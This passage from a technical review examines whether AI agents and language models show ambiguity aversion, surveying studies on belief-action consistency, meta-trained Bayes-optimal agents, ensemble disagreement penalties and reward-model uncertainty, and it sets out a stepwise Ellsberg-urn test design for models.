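Several recent studies measure how a model's forecasts relate to its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient's condition, the decision should not help predict who is ill once the stated probability is known. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding the decision to a statistical predictor of the illness cut the squared error by an average of 5 to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception among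 the 16 combinations.

A model can pass this test without being neutral towards ambiguity. Yamin and colleagues designed it to allow a wide class of nearly rational agents, including some that maximise their worst-case expected utility. For example, patients in two groups might each have a 0.5 chance of being ill, with thousands of similar cases on record for one group and almost none for the other. A model that diagnosed the first group and deferred on the second would be reacting to ambiguity. It would still pass, because half of each group is ill, so whether the model defers is unrelated to whether a patient is ill.

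Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden number per case could account for everything a model did. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social-science experiments. The models had to give probabilities in some answers and make decisions in others. Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, and a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

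Their decisions came in three versions that should be equivalent. For a risk-neutral agent, acting when the probability exceeds 1/3 is the same as treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or taking a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 otherwise. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the question was framed as a bet. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this effect. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible reason for the reluctance to bet. Ambiguity aversion is another, since the odds of every event were unknown. None of the questions offered a bet at known odds, which could have distinguished the two.

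They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and the predictions did not noticeably improve. If the model reacted strongly to ambiguity, the second number might have improved them, because capturing that reaction would require a separate number for how well the model knew the odds. The result is only weak evidence against such a reaction, because the questions were not designed to provoke one.

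Written reasoning makes it harder to compare a model's beliefs with its choices. When Smolin and Wilder sampled several chains of reasoning about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the chains. A tester who asks for a probability in one conversation and a choice in another may therefore be comparing two different beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) decoded beliefs from the models' internal activity and compared them with the models' actions. Reasoning reduced the average loss from acting against the decoded belief in all three sets of tasks, in one case from 0.47 to 0.27. The beliefs also became less certain, so the actions did not fit them better because the model was surer of its situation.

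A model's stated beliefs may also differ from those it has computed. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs decoded from a model's internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely in the early rounds than its stated beliefs did. Choices alone are no better a guide to a model's beliefs, because different combinations of belief and preference can produce the same choice, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also notes. A model can also choose exactly as a Bayesian would without computing either beliefs or expected utilities, as *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) points out, because many different beliefs lead to the same best action.

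## Training agents to ignore or respond to ambiguity

Training on log loss pushes a network towards the forecasts of a single-prior agent. Agents trained to earn reward need a separate argument, which applies to *meta-training*. In meta-training, a developer trains one agent with memory on many short tasks:

1. At the start of each episode, a program draws a task θ, such as a new urn, from a distribution p(θ). It doesn't tell the agent which task it drew.
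2. The agent acts for a fixed number of rounds, and its memory carries its observations, actions and rewards from one round to the next.
3. The memory resets, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the average reward per episode.

The weights stay fixed after training, so the agent learns about a new urn only through its memory, much as a language model learns from its prompt.

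### Why average reward makes an agent neutral

The argument parallels the one for log loss. Of the training episodes that share a history h, a share p(θ | h) come from task θ, and the agent has to use the same policy in all of them. The action with the highest average reward is the one that maximises

Σ_θ p(θ | h) · Q_θ(h, a),

where Q_θ(h, a) is the expected future reward in task θ from taking action a and then continuing with the same policy. A *Bayes-optimal policy* picks the best action in this sense after every history. It maximises expected utility, with the training distribution as its prior and reward as its utility. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out this theory.

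Such a policy is neutral to risk because only average reward counts. A guaranteed payoff of 0 is as good as a fair coin flip between +1 and −1. It is also neutral to ambiguity, because the possible tasks affect its choices only through their weighted average. In a single round, it values a bet on red at 0.5 for both the 50–50 urn and the one filled by coin flip, which holds either 30 or 70 red balls.

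Over several rounds, a neutral agent can prefer the less familiar option. Suppose it has two rounds, and in each it can bet on red from the coin-filled urn or take a known 0.52 chance of the same prize. Taking the known chance twice gives 1.04 expected wins. If it tries the urn first, it wins with probability 0.5. After a win it should stay with the urn, because the chance of red is now 0.58, and after a loss it should switch to the known 0.52. That gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 1.05 expected wins. A tester who looked only at the first choice could mistake it for a preference for ambiguity.

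In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 10 prediction tasks and 4 bandit tasks, all simple enough to solve exactly. In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options and learns their payoffs only by trying them. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the exact solutions, and training runs with different starting weights converged on them. The researchers could also translate a network's memory into the exact solution's running counts and reproduce its outputs. The reverse translation sometimes failed, probably because the networks also stored unnecessary details, such as the order of the observations.

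For the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues compared the rewards earned, because several policies can be equally good. This measure can't detect an agent that breaks ties in favour of the known option, because doing so doesn't reduce the reward. Detecting this habit requires Ellsberg's check, in which the known option is slightly worse.

### Training an agent to avoid or seek risk

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, kept the goal of maximising average reward but changed the experience the agent learned from. In their main task, the agent chose between two urns of ten marbles each. Green marbles were worth +1, red −1 and white 0. In the tests, one urn held only white marbles and the other held a mixture. In one version, the agent saw the contents of both urns and chose once. In another, it chose 20 times and saw only the marbles it drew.

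To produce sensitivity to risk, they made the agent's luck depend on its own estimates of value:

1. After the agent acts, the simulator draws ten candidate outcomes at the normal odds.
2. The agent's current value estimate V scores each candidate.
3. The simulator selects one, with probability proportional to exp(βV).

When β is 0, the odds are unchanged, and a negative β makes the agent unlucky. For example, an urn with five green and five red marbles normally pays 0 on average. With β = −1, many candidates and V equal to the payoff, green comes up only 12% of the time and the average falls to −0.76. An urn with one green, one red and eight white marbles also normally pays 0, but its average falls only to −0.21. The agent therefore learns to value an urn at roughly its mean payoff plus β times its variance.

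A neutral agent takes the mixed urn whenever it holds more green marbles than red. The agents trained with β = −1 chose the white urn most of the time. As β rose, agents chose the mixed urn more often, especially when its payoffs varied widely. With β = 0 they were close to neutral, and Grau-Moya and colleagues tentatively attribute the remaining difference to imperfections in the training algorithm. In each setting, five agents faced 66 mixtures with 100 orderings of the marbles, for a total of 33,000 choices. The results appear as colour maps of all the mixtures, so the direction of the change is clearer than its overall size.

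### Training a response to unfamiliar marbles

For ambiguity, the agent also needed a way to recognise that it lacked knowledge. Grau-Moya and colleagues used an ensemble:

1. They trained 20 agents separately on urns of red, green and white marbles, then froze their weights.
2. For each urn on offer, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 20 agents' value estimates.
3. They trained one more agent, the *meta-policy*, to choose using these summaries and its memory of past actions and rewards. Its urns also contained blue marbles, which the ensemble had never seen. Blue paid −1, 0, +1 or +2, depending on the experiment.
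4. They tested the whole system on urns with yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the meta-policy.

The 20 agents agreed about familiar marbles because they had all learned the same solution. Their training did not determine their response to yellow marbles, so their estimates differed, and the standard deviation rose with the number of yellow marbles. The meta-policy received only summaries of the estimates because the full list could have revealed the marbles' colours. It might then have learned that blue was bad, which would not help with yellow marbles.

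When blue marbles had given a reward of −1, the agent chose the white urn more often as the number of yellow marbles in the other urn grew. When blue marbles had given a positive reward, it did the opposite. In the 20-round version, every agent started with the urn whose marbles were all alike, because one draw reveals its value. After that, their choices diverged in the same directions as before. The method also worked in a small grid world where agents collected marbles for 80 steps. Agents with good experience of blue marbles picked up more of the unfamiliar grey ones than agents with bad experience. The agents with bad experience also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because they had more obstacles to avoid.

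However, the detector responds to unfamiliar inputs, not to unknown odds themselves. In the 20-round version, the contents of every urn are unknown at first, but the ensemble has trained on many such urns, so its members assign them similar values. An agent trained throughout on Ellsberg's unknown urn would treat it as a matter of risk. The ensemble's members could also assign the same wrong value to an unfamiliar marble, and the meta-policy would then get no warning.

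### Penalising disagreement directly

A developer can also build caution into the objective. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) combined an ensemble of networks with a robust objective. The networks all agreed about an action with a constant reward, so the agent preferred it to actions they disagreed about.

This approach is common in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed record and can't try anything new during training. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a neutral Bayesian agent, which has no penalty. The first example is a bandit with 100 rounds and a record covering only one option, which won half the time. The ensemble's disagreement was about ten times as large for the unseen option as for the recorded one. An agent with a large enough penalty never tried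 the unseen option, while the neutral agent tried it briefly and kept choosing it if it was better. If the unseen option wins 80% of the time, refusing to try it gives up about 30 wins in 100 rounds. If it wins 20% of the time, the neutral agent loses only a few wins before it switches back.

They then trained agents for simulated robots, using 100 learned models of each environment. They reduced the reward for each imagined step by λ times the models' disagreement about that step, divided by the average disagreement over the record. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

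| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Large penalties clearly lowered average scores, but the comparison favours the neutral agent because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings with λ at 0. The effect also depended on the dataset, and on one hopping task a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best rival algorithm with built-in caution averaged 83.6 on the first benchmark, above the neutral agent's 80.1. Ni and colleagues recommend neutrality mainly for records of poor quality or moderate coverage, provided the agent can safely adapt once deployed. For safety-critical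 uses, they suggest putting penalties back.

### A set of priors or a different objective?

Grau-Moya and colleagues call some of their agents ambiguity-averse and explain the term using a worst-case rule over several priors. The meta-policy instead maximises average reward, after training in which the marbles that caused disagreement gave a reward of −1. Given an urn with four green, two red and four yellow marbles, an ideal agent with this experience would expect a reward of (4 − 2 − 4)/10 = −0.2 and take the white urn. If blue marbles had given 0, it would expect 0.2 and take the mixture. A single pessimistic prior about unfamiliar marbles therefore explains these choices.

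They acknowledge that a test of ambiguity aversion has to swap the payoffs of the two colours, but their experiments did not include a swap. Suppose one bet pays +1 if a yellow marble is of a hidden good type and −1 otherwise, and another bet pays the reverse. An agent with a fixed belief about the marble can't strictly prefer a certain 0 to both bets. An agent that has learned to expect losses whenever the ensemble disagrees might refuse both, and so show the Ellsberg pattern without having a set of priors. A single prior could still explain the refusals if it allowed the marble's type to depend on the bet, as when a subject suspects that the experimenter fills the urn after the bet is chosen. To rule this out, the tester would need to give the agent experience of marbles whose type doesn't depend on the bet.

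Penalties for disagreement can be interpreted in two ways even when the formula is known. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, studied reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people will rate a language model's answers. Some developers train several and lower the reward for answers they disagree about, so that the language model can't exploit one network's errors. If p is the distribution of predicted rewards r, the lowered reward is

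−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)] = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

Here β is a positive constant that controls caution, unlike the β of Grau-Moya and colleagues. The right side is a worst case over many distributions Q, with a penalty for moving away from p. The left side uses p alone and values it as a risk-averse agent would. The two sides are always equal, so no choice based on this formula can show which description is correct. With two equally weighted predictions of 0.3 and 0.7 and β = 0.2, both sides equal 0.41. The smooth model gave the same value with k = 5, because its formula is this one with β = 1/k.

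An agent's choices can still show which kind of uncertainty it is averse to. With β = 0.2, applying the formula to the final win or loss produces risk aversion, giving any bet with an overall 0.5 chance of winning a value of 0.14, whether or not its odds are known. Applying it to the members' forecasts produces aversion to unknown odds, giving a bet with a known 0.5 chance a value of 0.5 and the unknown bet a value of 0.41.

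Two kinds of worst-case agent treat the hedge from the maxmin example differently. In that hedge, a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent holds. The first four agents in the table evaluate the whole plan, while the last evaluates each action separately.

| Agent, with members at 0.3 and 0.7 | Bet on the event | Bet against it | Coin decides which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
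| Pessimistic single prior | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Formula applied to forecasts, β = 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Worst case for the whole plan | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Worst case for each action | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) compares the two worst-case methods in training. An existing algorithm takes the lowest ensemble value for each action separately, even if the low values come from different members. The paper's alternative keeps each member's values together, so that a mixture of actions can hedge. On RiverSwim, a small navigation task where the optimal policy scores 100, the separate method scored 47 with the least data and the joint method scored 58. With a hundred times as much data, both scored 99. How an agent combines its ensemble's values can therefore matter as much as how cautious it is, but mainly when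 data are scarce.

When a language model is trained with cautious reward models, the penalty teaches it to avoid answers that the reward models score differently. The model may still choose bets with unknown odds, because the penalty does not discourage an answer that chooses the unknown urn if all the reward models give that answer a high score.

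## Designing a choice test that rules out a pessimistic single prior

A model's training objective and forecasts don't determine how it will bet, so a tester has to offer it bets. The simplest test describes Ellsberg's two urns, offers a prize for drawing red and asks the model to choose an urn. Choosing the urn with the known mix could reflect ambiguity aversion, but it could also reflect a belief that red is rare in the other urn, a habit of breaking ties in favor of known odds, suspicion of the tester, difficulty with complicated odds, or a preference for whichever option comes first. Each step below rules out at least one of these other explanations or measures what remains.

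### Step 1: bet on both colours

In a new conversation, the tester asks the same question with the prize for black instead of red. This rules out a pessimistic single prior as the explanation for choosing the known urn both times, because such a prior can favour the known urn for only one of the colours.

A test that omits the second bet can badly overstate ambiguity aversion. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve gave people Ellsberg's three-colour problem with a deck of cards in place of the urn. Subjects knew the share of red cards but not how the rest divided into black and white. The experimenters varied the share of red to find r₁, the share at which each subject was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and then r₂, the share at which the subject was indifferent between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white".

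Someone who thinks black is rarer than white might be indifferent between red and black when red makes up 28% of the deck, so that r₁ is 0.28. This looks like aversion to the unknown colour, but the same belief also makes r₂ equal to 0.28, whereas an ambiguity-averse subject has r₁ below r₂. In the third version of the experiment, 73% of the observations had r₁ on the averse side of 1/3, in line with the 60 to 70% that other studies commonly report, but only 48% had r₂ on the averse side. When Binmore and colleagues required both, theories with strong ambiguity aversion performed badly. About a third of the observations fitted subjects who treated black and white as equally likely, and the best-fitting model needed only a modest bias towards aversion.

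### Step 2: break ties

Some of that 73% may have been neutral. When exactly a third of the cards are red, a neutral subject is indifferent between red and black, so one who happens to choose red looks averse. The two-urn test has the same weakness.

The fix is to make the known urn slightly worse, with 49 red balls, 49 black and 2 green. The unknown urn still holds 100 balls, all red or black. Let q be the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Then:

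- taking the known urn for red requires q ≤ 0.49;
- taking the known urn for black requires 1 − q ≤ 0.49.

If an agent chose the known urn for both colours, its probabilities for the two colours in the unknown urn would sum to at most 0.98, but they have to sum to 1. No single prior permits both choices, even if the agent is exactly indifferent on one of them. A neutral agent now strictly prefers the unknown urn for both colours. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) describes another way to break ties, which keeps the odds equal and pays a small bonus for winning the unknown bet.

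A model might overlook two green balls and treat the known urn as 50–50, so the tester should repeat the test with 45 red, 45 black and 10 green balls, and again with 40, 40 and 20. An agent that thinks red's chance in the unknown urn lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and puts weight 0.75 on the worst case, values a bet on that urn at 0.40. It should prefer the known urn when that urn has 45 red balls and be indifferent when it has 40. The tester should also include a catch trial in which all 100 balls in the known urn are green, so a bet on it can't win. A model that still picks the known urn is following a habit or has not read the question.

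A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose half its answers come from reasoning that red is rare and half from reasoning that black is rare. The model then chooses the known urn 50% of the time for each colour, and pairing the samples would produce some apparent Ellsberg patterns by chance. A better statistic is the sum of the known-urn frequencies for red and black. In the 49–49–2 design, this sum can't exceed 1 for any mixture of single-prior agents, even with random slips, provided that the slips are equally likely in both directions and happen less than half the time. Frequencies of 0.8 and 0.7 sum to 1.5, so they need another explanation.

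A similar design tests for ambiguity seeking. The tester puts the 2 green balls in the unknown urn, leaving 98 that are red or black, and returns the known urn to 50 red and 50 black. No single prior can then explain choosing the unknown urn for both colours, because red and black would each need a probability of at least 0.5, and their probabilities sum to only 0.98.

### Step 3: remove suspicion

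Steps 1 and 2 can't detect a single-prior agent that suspects the tester of filling the urn to make its bet lose. To address this suspicion, Binmore and colleagues counted out the cards in front of their subjects and shuffled them by machine. They suggest this as one reason they found so little ambiguity aversion. A language model has only the prompt, so it can't watch such a demonstration.

One remedy is to let the model pick its colour. The prompt states that someone filled and sealed the urn beforehand without knowing which colour the model would choose. An agent with a single prior then picks the colour it thinks more likely, which it gives a chance of at least 0.5, so it turns down the urn with a known 0.49 chance of winning. No agent that has a single prior and accepts the prompt's description would choose the known urn, so the test now needs only one question.

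The other remedy is to let a fair coin pick the winning colour *after* the model has chosen its urn. As with the coin-flip hedge under the maxmin rule, the chance of winning from the unknown urn is then exactly 0.5, even if someone filled the urn out of malice. The economist Howard Raiffa used this argument against Ellsberg in 1961. If the model sees the coin land before choosing an urn, it faces an ordinary bet on one colour.

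The coin removes the ambiguity along with the suspicion, so this version can only serve as a control for the main test. A maxmin agent that evaluates the whole plan values it at 0.5 and should take it over the known 0.49. If a model prefers the known urn in the main test but accepts the coin version, ambiguity aversion remains a good explanation. If it refuses the coin version too, something other than ambiguity aversion is probably involved.

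People can care a great deal about who filled the urn. Chen points out that the experimenter in a typical Ellsberg study knows the contents and the subject doesn't, and that it is usually sensible to avoid betting against better-informed people. In his first experiment, 418 people in Zurich each sent a symbol, such as a heart or a smiley, to the others in their session. They could bet on which symbol most of the others had sent, or on a fair coin. The symbol bets, whose odds were unknown, were more popular than the coin in 14 of 16 sessions. A follow-up that paid people for their choices had a similar result.

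This reversal is less surprising than it looks, because participants chose which symbol to bet on. Anyone who thought one symbol even slightly more popular would have thought that betting on it gave them a better than even chance. Participants were also much more likely to bet on the symbol they had sent themselves, as if they expected others to choose alike. Chen accepts that such beliefs may have outweighed a small amount of ambiguity aversion. His experiment shows that the usual preference for known odds can disappear, but not that asymmetric information alone made it disappear.

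A tester can tell the model that a stranger with no stake in the bet filled the unknown urn, then repeat the test with an earlier participant and with an opponent who profits if the model loses. If the model prefers the known urn only when the opponent filled the other one, suspicion explains the preference. However, the prompt should not say that someone filled the urn *at random*, because that supplies a distribution over the contents and turns the bet into a two-stage bet with known odds.

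### Step 4: check for trouble with two-stage odds

Many people avoid unknown odds even when doing so can't help them. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, offered 27 subjects a choice of three bets, each paying $10. One was on drawing white from an urn with 49 white and 51 red balls. The other two were on drawing green and on drawing yellow from a second urn, which held those two colours in unknown proportion. Before the bet, a monitor would draw two balls from the second urn, replacing each. Subjects had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result.

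The most popular plan, chosen by 13 of the 27, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each. Betting on white after either mixed result is a mistake under every standard theory of ambiguity aversion. If a share ω of the balls is green, green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green each have probability ω(1 − ω), so the two orders are equally likely. After a mixed result, someone who bets on green for one order and yellow for the other therefore wins half the time, whatever the urn holds, while a bet on white wins 49% of the time.

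Of the 27 participants, 18 chose a plan that was worse than another available plan for every mixed urn. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for this share is 46% to 83%. Of the 17 who chose white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have chosen it without seeing any draws, compared with 2 of the 9 whose plans fitted a single prior. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that the same impulse drives both choices, and that ambiguity aversion as economists model it may not explain the original Ellsberg pattern either.

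The two-ball urn leads to a similar result in a much larger sample. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, asked 708 Americans to value bets that paid $3 if two balls, drawn with replacement from the same urn, matched in colour. With a 50–50 urn, the chance of a match is 0.5. With any other mix of two colours it is higher (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for a 60–40 urn), so the unknown urn is at least as good as the known one. Reports give two figures for the share who chose the worse option, because there were two comparisons. In the like-for-like comparison, with two draws from each urn, 44.6% valued the known urn more highly. The often-quoted 55% comes from comparing two draws from the unknown urn with a single draw from the known one.

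Noisy valuations would make some people appear to prefer the worse urn, so the averages are better evidence than either share. On average, people valued the two-draw bet from the known urn 8.5% more, a difference too large to put down to chance. Jabarian and Lazarus also tested comprehension by giving 179 subjects extra information about the urn. These subjects valued the matching bet at $2.08 on average when the urn held 95 to 100 red balls, and at $0.99 when it held 40 to 60. So most understood that lopsided urns are better, but it is less clear that they had worked out that the 50–50 urn is the worst case.

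Halevy's explanation is that people struggle with odds that come in stages. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, had 142 people pick a colour and then state the lowest price at which they would sell the bet, for each of four urns of ten balls:

1. five red and five black;
2. an unknown mix;
3. a number of red balls drawn from a bag of tickets marked 0 to 10;
4. either all red or all black, with equal chances.

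The chance of winning is known to be 0.5 for every urn except the second. Of the 114 people who priced the unknown urn differently from the first, 113 also did not give the three known urns the same price. Of the 28 who priced the unknown urn the same as the first, 22 gave all three known urns the same price. If the two pricing patterns were unrelated, only about 4 or 5 of the 28 would have done so.

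Halevy counted people as neutral or consistent only if their prices matched exactly, so careless pricing could create some of the overlap. But in the 2022 version of their paper, Jabarian and Lazarus cite a replication that corrected for measurement error and found a correlation close to 1. Other evidence suggests a weaker link. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, most ambiguity-neutral subjects valued two-stage odds inconsistently, and almost a quarter of those who handled two-stage odds correctly were not ambiguity-neutral. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) found that most people handle two-stage odds correctly when the numbers are simple enough.

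A tester can check a model for the same difficulty by replacing the unknown urn with the coin-filled one, which holds 30 or 70 red balls depending on a fair coin. The chance of red is known to be 0.5, so a model that is averse only to unknown odds should choose this urn over the one with a known 0.49 chance. A model that refuses it has trouble with two-stage odds or dislikes them. The two-ball bet is a useful second check because, with 49 red, 49 black and 2 green balls in the known urn, the chance of a match is 0.48 for that urn and at least 0.5 for the unknown one.

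### Step 5: measure the strength

Choices at 0.49 show which option an agent prefers but little about how strongly. Economists measure that strength with the *matching probability* m(E), the known chance of a prize that the agent finds exactly as good as a bet on event E for the same prize. Because both options offer the same prize, its utility cancels.

Measuring two separate attitudes requires at least three events, such as drawing red, black or yellow from an urn whose whole composition is unknown. Let m_s be the average matching probability for the three single colours, and m_c the average for the three pairs, such as "red or black". Aurélien Baillon and colleagues proposed two indexes in 2018:

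aversion = 1 − m_c − m_s

insensitivity = 3 × [1/3 − (m_c − m_s)].

Under any single prior, the probabilities of the three colours sum to 1 and those of the three pairs sum to 2. The averages are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, and both indexes are zero however pessimistic the prior is about one colour, so the tester doesn't need to know what the agent believes. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) is based on this cancelling and extends the method to other collections of events.

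Insensitivity means reacting too little to differences in likelihood. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* describes it as a tendency to treat likelihoods as fifty-fifty. The next table gives both indexes for three agents. The first agent's best estimates are 0.5 for red, 0.3 for black and 0.2 for yellow. It has a range 0.4 wide around each event's probability and puts weight 0.75 on the worst case. Its range for red is 0.3 to 0.7, so it values that bet at 0.40, like the agent in Step 2.

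| Matching probability | Weighted best and worst case | Single prior, pessimistic about red | Treats every event as 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Black | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Yellow | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Red or black | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Red or yellow | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Black or yellow | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| m_s | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| m_c | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
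| **Aversion** | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Insensitivity** | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

For the first agent, the insensitivity index equals the width of its ranges. Henkel (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, shows that this holds whenever the credal set mixes one reference distribution with all the others in fixed proportions. Aversion is then the width times (2a − 1), where a is the weight on the worst case, so the two indexes together determine both the belief and the attitude, though they may not for other sets. Henkel also tested the link in people who bet on future weather. Those who reported wider probability ranges were more insensitive, with raw correlations of 0.40 to 0.54, and their ranges were unrelated to aversion. The same link may not hold for a language model.

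Binmore and colleagues used *titration* to find a matching probability. This is a series of choices in which each answer determines the next question. Three choices were enough to place a subject in one of eight intervals, but a slip on the first question sends the search to the wrong half of the scale. It is easy to ask a model many questions, so a full grid is safer. The tester offers each bet against known chances of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, each in a new conversation, and finds the chance at which the model switches. With six events, 19 levels and 20 samples at each, that takes 2,280 answers.

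Random answers shrink the differences between results, which can be mistaken for insensitivity. The tester should therefore repeat the procedure with an urn known to hold 50 red, 30 black and 20 yellow balls. Both indexes should then be zero. If either is not, the cause is the procedure or the way the model handles known odds.

### Step 6: control the prompt

The order of the options alone can produce the Ellsberg pattern. Suppose a model picks the first option 70% of the time, regardless of the urns. If the known urn always comes first, the model picks it 70% of the time for red and 70% for black. These frequencies sum to 1.4, above the limit for a single prior. If the tester lists each urn first equally often, both frequencies fall to 50% and the pattern disappears. Labels such as "A" and "B" should also be swapped equally often. Two colours, two orders and two ways to assign the labels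 make eight prompts. For each colour, the tester should average over the orders and labels before adding the two frequencies. Display order can affect people too. Chen's subjects were less likely to bet on the unknown urn when one particular symbol appeared first, for no reason he could identify.

The questions about the two colours should be asked in separate conversations. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, recommend keeping a series of questions in one conversation because human subjects also answer in sequence. That is reasonable for many experiments, but here the model can see its first answer and may repeat it for consistency. It can also hedge. If the prompt says that one of the two bets will be chosen at random to count, then taking the unknown urn for both colours wins with probability 0.5, just as in the coin version. An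 ambiguity-averse model that noticed this would look neutral. Binmore and colleagues had the same concern about their first two versions and removed the easiest such hedge from the third, although ambiguity aversion remained slight.

Wang and colleagues advise running each model at its developer's default temperature, but the defaults for the four models they tested were 1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. A lower temperature makes the likelier answer more frequent, so comparing models at their defaults confuses a difference in settings with a difference in attitude. For one-word answers to a given pair of prompts, changing the temperature never moves the sum of the two frequencies from one side of 1 to the other. But at temperature 0, the model always gives its likeliest answer. Frequencies of 0.8 and 0.4 then become 1 and 0, which sum to exactly 1, so an averse pattern turns into a pessimistic one.

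The answer format can matter as much. Wang and colleagues found that restricting answers to multiple choice made two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, less consistent in how they divided a budget. In games such as dividing money with a stranger, the restriction significantly changed the answers of all four models about half the time. *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026) found that people showed a much weaker Ellsberg pattern when they ranked how strongly they disbelieved statements about the urn instead of betting on it. A tester should ask for the choice both as a letter and in the model's own words, and should report how often the model refuses to bet. If a model refuses more often when the unknown urn is attractive, dropping the refusals will bias the result.

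The stakes are hypothetical, since nobody can pay a model. Wang and colleagues still recommend stating a payment rule, though they conjecture that leaving it out would change little. The tester can check whether the stakes matter by running the bets for $1, $1,000 and points. When there is only one prize, its size shouldn't affect the choice under any rule in this report. If it does, the model may be reacting to the mention of large sums.

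Finally, Ellsberg's urns are famous, so a model may recall what people usually choose or the choice described as rational in textbooks, which can create the pattern or hide it. The best defence is to disguise the problem and compare the results with those for the urns. For example, a warehouse might hold 100 sealed parcels, each containing a left-hand or a right-hand glove, with the prize depending on which kind a clerk opens. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) provides less familiar structures to adapt, with human answers for comparison. In one, an urn holds exactly one red ball among 5 to 12, and the other colours are unspecified. In another, even the total number of balls is unknown.

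A disguise can introduce new beliefs, because a model may think that one kind of glove is more common. Having the model bet on both sides controls for this in the two-outcome test, and the indexes in Step 5 control for it with three outcomes. Changing the numbers is another way to detect a model that recites the usual answer. Such a model will still choose the known urn when it holds 20 red, 20 black and 60 green balls, which very few agents that weigh the odds would do.

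### Matching answers to explanations

In the table below, the known urn always gives a 0.49 chance of winning. "Known" means that the agent takes the known urn, and "other" means that it takes the bet offered beside it. The first three bets use the unknown urn. The tester names red in the first and black in the second, and in the third the agent chooses a colour after the urn is sealed. In the fourth, a coin flip determines the colour after the agent has chosen an urn. The last bet uses the coin-filled urn. An ambiguity-seeking agent gives the same answers as a neutral one here, and only the reversed test in Step 2 separates them. The worst-case agents here have a credal set wide enough to make the unknown bet worth less than 0.49.

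| Explanation | Red | Black | Own colour | Coin picks colour | Coin-filled urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral single prior | Other | Other | Other | Other | Other |
| Single prior, pessimistic about red | Known | Other | Other | Other | Other |
| Suspicion that the tester stacks the urn against the named colour | Known | Known | Other | Other | Other |
| Ambiguity aversion, worst case for the whole plan | Known | Known | Known | Other | Other |
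| Ambiguity aversion, worst case for each action | Known | Known | Known | Known | Other |
| Dislike of two-stage odds, or trouble with them | Known | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Preference for the first option | Whichever is first | Whichever is first | Whichever is first | Whichever is first | Whichever is first |

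## What language models chose in Ellsberg tests

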